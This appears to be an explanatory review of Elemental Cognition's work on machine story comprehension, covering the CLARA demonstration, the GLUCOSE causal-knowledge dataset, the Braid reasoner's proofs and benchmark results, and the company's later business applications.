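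After each story, the system saves the story model and what it has learned. Ferrucci and colleagues sketch a path from kindergarten stories through middle-school texts to high-school and university material, with the world model growing at every stage. They also expected people to benefit from the conversations. In one mode, the users are students, and the system switches between asking questions to learn and to teach, depending on whether it or the student reads better.

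### CLARA in May 2020

WIRED's profile of Ferrucci describes a working system called CLARA (Collaborative Learning and Reading Agent). Ferrucci demonstrated it to the magazine using the story of Fernando's and Zoey's plants. CLARA asked whether it made sense that Fernando put his plant in the window because he wanted it to be healthy. Ferrucci clicked "yes", and CLARA added the answer to its store of knowledge and asked more questions about the story.

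According to WIRED, CLARA began with a little core knowledge, such as the fact that events happen in time and cause other events. Crowd workers added facts on particular topics, such as that light helps plants thrive and that windows let light in. CLARA combined these facts with language models to reach conclusions that nobody had entered. If it found a contradiction, it could ask a person which statement was more often true. This is a sensible way to handle general beliefs, most of which have exceptions, but it doesn't settle which statement is true in a particular story. For example, a character might not pay at her own birthday dinner, even though restaurant customers usually do.

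CLARA seems to have developed from the 2016 design. Both start from basic notions such as time and cause, draw on crowd workers, and propose an interpretation for a person to confirm. But this link is an inference, since neither WIRED nor the patents identify CLARA as the patented system.

The demonstration shows that CLARA could form a good hypothesis about a motive and put it in clear English, but it provides much less evidence about learning. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and if CLARA was already 90% sure of Fernando's motive, it could expect to gain only about half a bit by asking. The answer becomes valuable if it also helps with every later story in which someone looks after a plant. If answers do carry over in this way, CLARA should need fewer questions for the hundredth story than for the first. Elemental Cognition doesn't appear to have published those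 numbers, or any other measure of how much the system learned per question.

Outside researchers gave WIRED mixed opinions. Roger Levy, who studies language and cognition at MIT, thought the project was very challenging but its goal was important. Ernest Davis of New York University, who had worked on common sense in AI for decades, agreed that the problem was central but suspected that the field might still be missing something fundamental. Yejin Choi, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had led work on COMET, another attempt to combine neural networks with explicit common-sense knowledge. She found the approach reasonable at a high level but wanted to see how CLARA worked inside before judging it. She expected it to handle toy examples but doubted it would extend to common sense in general.

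Choi's doubt is the most damaging of these because it bears on Ferrucci's claim that people need only a limited number of frameworks. If he was right, the system should ask fewer questions per story as it reads more. Elemental Cognition could have answered her with a chart of questions per story, but WIRED reported that the company had released neither its code nor the details of its system. The patent was already public by then, but outsiders couldn't tell from it how well CLARA worked.

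Ferrucci proposed to address the problem of scale by asking more people. He told WIRED that he was open to partnerships, and suggested that users of a search engine or a personal assistant might help to teach the system. He also suggested a program that would question students about a text they had read, both to check their understanding and to add to its own knowledge, much as in the patent. For specialist subjects he counted on experts, whom O'Reilly called "human mentors".

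Newer language models soon weakened the case for collecting everyday facts this way. Questions are still necessary when the answer isn't common knowledge, such as what a particular customer wants or which of two readings an expert intended. CLARA's questions about plants were practice for such conversations. However, the company's published experiments from 2020 concern everyday knowledge, starting with GLUCOSE, a crowdsourced dataset of causal explanations.

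## How the system explains why a character acts

In *GLUCOSE*, Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) set out to collect the causal knowledge that readers use without noticing it. They thank Ferrucci, who isn't an author, for his insights and support. In their main example story, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee.

### Ten kinds of cause and effect

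Crowd workers took one sentence of a story at a time and looked for ten things, five that led to the event and five that followed from it. They wrote each answer twice, once as a specific statement about the story and once as an *inference rule*, a general if-then statement that should also apply elsewhere. For the sentence in which Gage turns his bike, six of the ten apply:

| What the worker looks for | In Gage's story | As a general rule |
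|---|---|---|
| An event that caused or enabled it | A car turned in front of him | If something turns in front of your vehicle, you turn away from it |
| An emotion or basic drive behind it | He wants safety | People who want safety move away from dangerous things |
| A location that enabled it | He was close to the car | Being close to something lets you move away from it |
| A possession that enabled it | He has a bike | Having something lets you move it |
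| An event that it caused or enabled | He fell off | Turning your vehicle can make you fall off |
| A change of location | He was further from the car | Moving away from something puts you further from it |

The other four cover any other attribute that made the event possible, and any emotion, change of possession or other change the event caused.

The rules don't separate causing from enabling, because workers in the pilot studies disagreed too much about which was which. The difference matters if a machine is going to reason with the rules. For example, Gage needed to have a bike in order to turn it, but having the bike didn't cause him to turn it.

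371 workers produced about 670,000 annotations, or 335,000 pairs of a specific statement and a general rule, on 4,881 five-sentence stories with vocabulary suited to children aged five to eight. The workers earned $1.60 per sentence on average. The copy of the dataset described in Hugging Face's *GLUCOSE* has about 65,500 submissions for training, which would have cost around $105,000 at that rate. Little of this knowledge was available elsewhere. The team compared its general rules with ATOMIC, the collection of if-then statements behind COMET, and found an overlap of at most 7.8% for any of the ten kinds.

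Even so, no list of rules could cover every story, so the team wanted a model that could write new rules. They tested several models on 500 sentences from stories outside the training data, and crowd workers rated the answers from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct). The ranges below run from the lowest-rated of the ten kinds to the highest. T5 is a Google language model about the same size as the GPT-2 used here.

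| | Specific statements | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without GLUCOSE training | 0.6–1.2 | – |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on GLUCOSE | 1.6–2.2 | 1.1–2.1 |
| T5 fine-tuned on GLUCOSE | 2.2–2.8 | 1.7–2.7 |
| People | 2.5–3.0 | 2.4–2.7 |

One test story begins with Karen making a pan of lasagna. According to Kalyanpur's slides, *Causal Knowledge Graphs for Natural Language Understanding*, the untrained GPT-2 answered that she had to be in front of a TV to do this, while the fine-tuned T5 answered that she had to be in the kitchen.

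The improvement is large, but the test favoured clear cases. The test included a question only if three of the best workers had answered it in nearly the same words, and the judges came from the same group of top-rated workers. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought the real test should use arbitrary, naturally occurring stories. They also scored each answer separately, so a model lost no points for contradicting itself within a story, even though explaining what a character does requires several rules that fit together.

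### Why Zoey puts her plant near the window

Braid, the company's logical reasoner, had to fit them together. In *Braid*, Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci (2022) use a shortened version of the plant story in which Zoey puts her mint plant near a sunny window straight away. The question is "Why does Zoey place the plant near the window?" Braid has to show how it reaches its answer, whereas CLARA had asked a person to confirm a guess about Fernando's motive.

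A program called a semantic parser first turns the story into logical statements. It labels the action in the key sentence as e2 and records separately that e2 is a "put" action, that Zoey performs it, that she moves the plant, and that the plant ends up near the window. The question becomes similar statements about a "place" action, e3, plus `motivates(Zoey, e3, ?goal)`, where `?goal` is the blank to fill.

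Braid then works backwards. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the statement it is trying to prove, takes the rule's conditions as the next things to prove, and continues until it reaches facts in the story. For questions about motives, it starts from a rule that the researchers supplied: a goal motivates an action if the character has the goal and the action leads to it. So Braid first looks for things Zoey wants, then tries to prove that each one comes about and checks whether her action is part of the proof.

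The story doesn't mention that light is good for plants, or that Zoey cares about hers. To fill such gaps, Braid translates the statement it is trying to prove into English, along with the facts of the story, and gives them to the model trained on GLUCOSE. The model writes possible rules, each with a confidence, and the parser turns them back into logic. The finished proof uses three of these rules:

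| Step in the proof | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zoey bought the plant, so she has it | Hand-written meaning of "buy" | 1.0 |
| She has the plant, so she wants it to be healthy | GLUCOSE model | 0.8 |
| The window is sunny, so light reaches it | Hand-written meaning of "sunny" | 1.0 |
| She put the plant near the window, so it is near the window | Hand-written meaning of "put" | 1.0 |
| Light reaches the window and the plant is near it, so light reaches the plant | GLUCOSE model | 0.7 |
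| Light reaches the plant, so it becomes healthy | GLUCOSE model | 0.65 |
| "Put" and "place" are the same action here | Approximate matching | 0.9 |

A traditional reasoner would fail at the last step, because "put" and "place" are different symbols. Braid uses BERT, another language model from Google, to turn words into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Braid also compares who did each action, to what, and where. In both actions, Zoey moves the plant to the window, so the match is strong.

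When Braid finds several proofs, it chooses between them with integer linear programming, a standard method for making yes-or-no choices under constraints. A valid proof must include the answer, exactly one fact or rule to support each claim, and all the conditions of each rule it uses. Braid picks the valid proof whose confidences have the highest product. For the steps above, this is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.33. The true score may be lower, because the published proof leaves out the confidences of the facts from the parser and shows no figure for the starting rule about motives.

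The score is useful mainly for ranking proofs. A score of 0.33 can't be read as a one-in-three chance that the explanation is right, because the steps aren't independent and nobody checked whether rules with a confidence of 0.65 are right 65% of the time. The ranking also favours short proofs. Eight steps at 0.9 each multiply to 0.43, so a proof with a single step at 0.5 would rank higher.

The proof also lacks two things the Template of Understanding requires of a motive. It doesn't compare Zoey's choice with an alternative, such as leaving the plant in the dark, and it doesn't include her beliefs. It shows that light will make the plant healthy, but not that she knows this. The omission is harmless here because she is right, but it matters when a character is mistaken. Mr. Green drove past the Sun Hotel because he wanted to get there and trusted the old man's directions. His driving didn't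 lead to his goal, and Braid's rule about motives doesn't include the false belief that explains why he drove that way.

### Correcting one step

A second proof in Kalyanpur's slides explains why Fernando bought a mint plant. He likes the minty smell of the leaves, and the plant has leaves. A thing may share the attributes of its parts, so the plant smells minty. Someone who likes a property of a thing may like the thing, and people buy things they like. You might accept the conclusion but object to the rule about parts, since a car with leather seats isn't itself made of leather.

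Braid lets users reject a single rule or a single match, and each rejection becomes a training example for the network responsible. Rejecting the rule about light provides an example for the rule-writing model, while rejecting the match between "put" and "place" provides one for the matching function. This feedback is much more informative than marking an ordinary question-answering network's final answer as wrong. It would also have helped CLARA, which could learn from a "no" that its guess about Fernando was wrong but not which assumption had caused the error.

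However, the correction is less certain to last than it would have been in the 2016 design, which was to keep its general beliefs in a store where a person could delete a bad one. Kalyanpur argues that a trained model is more valuable than a fixed store because it can produce rules for any new story. The GLUCOSE results support this, since looking up the most similar existing entries scored 0.5 out of 3 on general rules, while the fine-tuned T5 averaged 2.3. But a network can produce a bad rule again after retraining, perhaps in different words. Kalyanpur and colleagues didn't report how much corrections improved Braid.

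### Two tests of Braid

The test closest to the company's goal was very small. Without training on the task, Braid correctly answered 30 of 50 questions (60%) about ten children's stories, compared with 19 (38%) for rival systems that the researchers don't name. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Braid's lead would run from about 3 to 41 percentage points. They weren't fully independent, because each story had five questions on average. That adds to the uncertainty, although giving every system the same questions would reduce it. Braid was probably better than its rivals, but the test was too small to show by how much. The researchers also don't explain how they marked the answers or whether a right answer needed a sound proof.

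For a larger test, the team used the Story Cloze Test, which gives four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one story, Rick grows up in a troubled home, joins a gang, gets shot in a robbery and changes his ways. The system has to choose whether the story ends with Rick happy or with him joining a gang. The test had 1,871 stories, and guessing would get half of them right.

Braid handled this test quite differently from the story about Zoey's plant. The researchers defined 19 kinds of situation by hand, such as a pleasant surprise or persistence that pays off, then read 350 stories and sorted them into these kinds. They called the kinds *frames*, but each is only a label, whereas the patent's frame for a restaurant meal lists the expected events. One network learned to predict the label from a story's first four sentences, and another learned to predict whether an ending fitted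 the story and the label. Braid combined their scores across all the labels.

| System | Correct endings |
|---|---|
| T5 choosing the ending directly (the team's baseline) | 86.15% |
| Braid, using the text | 87.17% |
| Braid, using logical forms | 87.76% |
| Braid, using logical forms and networks first trained on GLUCOSE | 89.88% |
| Best rival listed, based on BERT | 90.6% |

The best version of Braid got about 70 more stories right than the baseline. It got about 13 fewer than the best rival, a difference too small to show which is better. More than half of its gain over the baseline came with the GLUCOSE training, which the baseline did not have, so it isn't clear how much the labels contributed. A T5 model trained on GLUCOSE that chose endings directly might have done just as well.

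Kalyanpur and colleagues say the labels give Braid an advantage over other systems by explaining its choices. This is doubtful, because the network that evaluates an ending receives the whole story as well as the label, so it could pick the right ending without using the label. Even if it does use the label, "persistence that pays off" explains much less about a character's reasons than the proof about Zoey does.

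### Critics of datasets who built one

The critique by Dunietz and colleagues and GLUCOSE were published only a few months apart. GLUCOSE is a huge dataset with a test set and an automatic score that other researchers could try to beat. Jennifer Chu-Carroll co-wrote both papers. Data collection had started by September 2019, the date of a sample entry on Hugging Face. Ferrucci, who co-wrote the critique, then helped to build a reasoner that got its knowledge of plants from a network trained on this data. The hand-written rules in the proof about Zoey are the starting rule about motives and rules for the meanings of "buy", "put" and "sunny".

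Dunietz and colleagues objected to collecting questions without first deciding what a reader needs to know. The GLUCOSE team did decide this first, using psychological research on what readers keep track of. The Braid team wrote that they chose the GLUCOSE model because its rules follow the dimensions of the template. They mostly do for causes, motives and locations, but none of the ten kinds of rule covers when something happened or how long it lasted.

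The team also chose the content partly for convenience. It began with 18 kinds of explanation, kept the ten that workers could reliably tell apart, and built its test from the questions on which workers agreed. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but they let the crowd's habits influence what the system learns and what the test measures, which was a large part of the original complaint.

The other defence is that people can inspect the result. Braid's rules are readable, and the proof about Zoey depends on them, so it fails without the rule about light. This is an advantage over asking a language model to justify an answer it has already given. But inspecting the proof doesn't reveal why the network proposed the rule or scored it 0.65, so a person still has to judge whether the rule is true.

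GLUCOSE gives some support to Ferrucci's claim that a limited number of frameworks is enough to interpret the world, because ten general questions were enough to organise hundreds of thousands of explanations. However, the stories were all short, simple and about everyday life, so they couldn't show whether new subjects would need new kinds of question.

### From stories to airline tickets

Elemental Cognition later applied its mix of language models and logic to business problems. By May 2023 it had completed trials of a planner for round-the-world tickets with the airline alliance oneworld. Customers using the planner were four times as likely to create a bookable itinerary as those using the standard interface, according to oneworld (2023). Language models have a smaller role in the planner than in Braid. They help staff write down the fare rules and put the answers into ordinary English,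 while a reasoning engine produces every itinerary, according to Google Cloud's *oneworld*. This design suits a business whose rules are already explicit, and it avoids the problem of teaching a machine what everyone knows. By December 2024, Ferrucci had left the company to run the non-profit Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Generative AI can’t shake its reliability problem*. In late 2025, Elemental Cognition's website advertised "neuro-symbolic" applications for business and didn't mention stories. The company had about 11 employees that December, by the rough estimate in LeadIQ's *Elemental Cognition Employee Directory*. Ferrucci was still the institute's managing director in June 2026, and its biography of him, *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, describes Elemental Cognition's work in the past tense.
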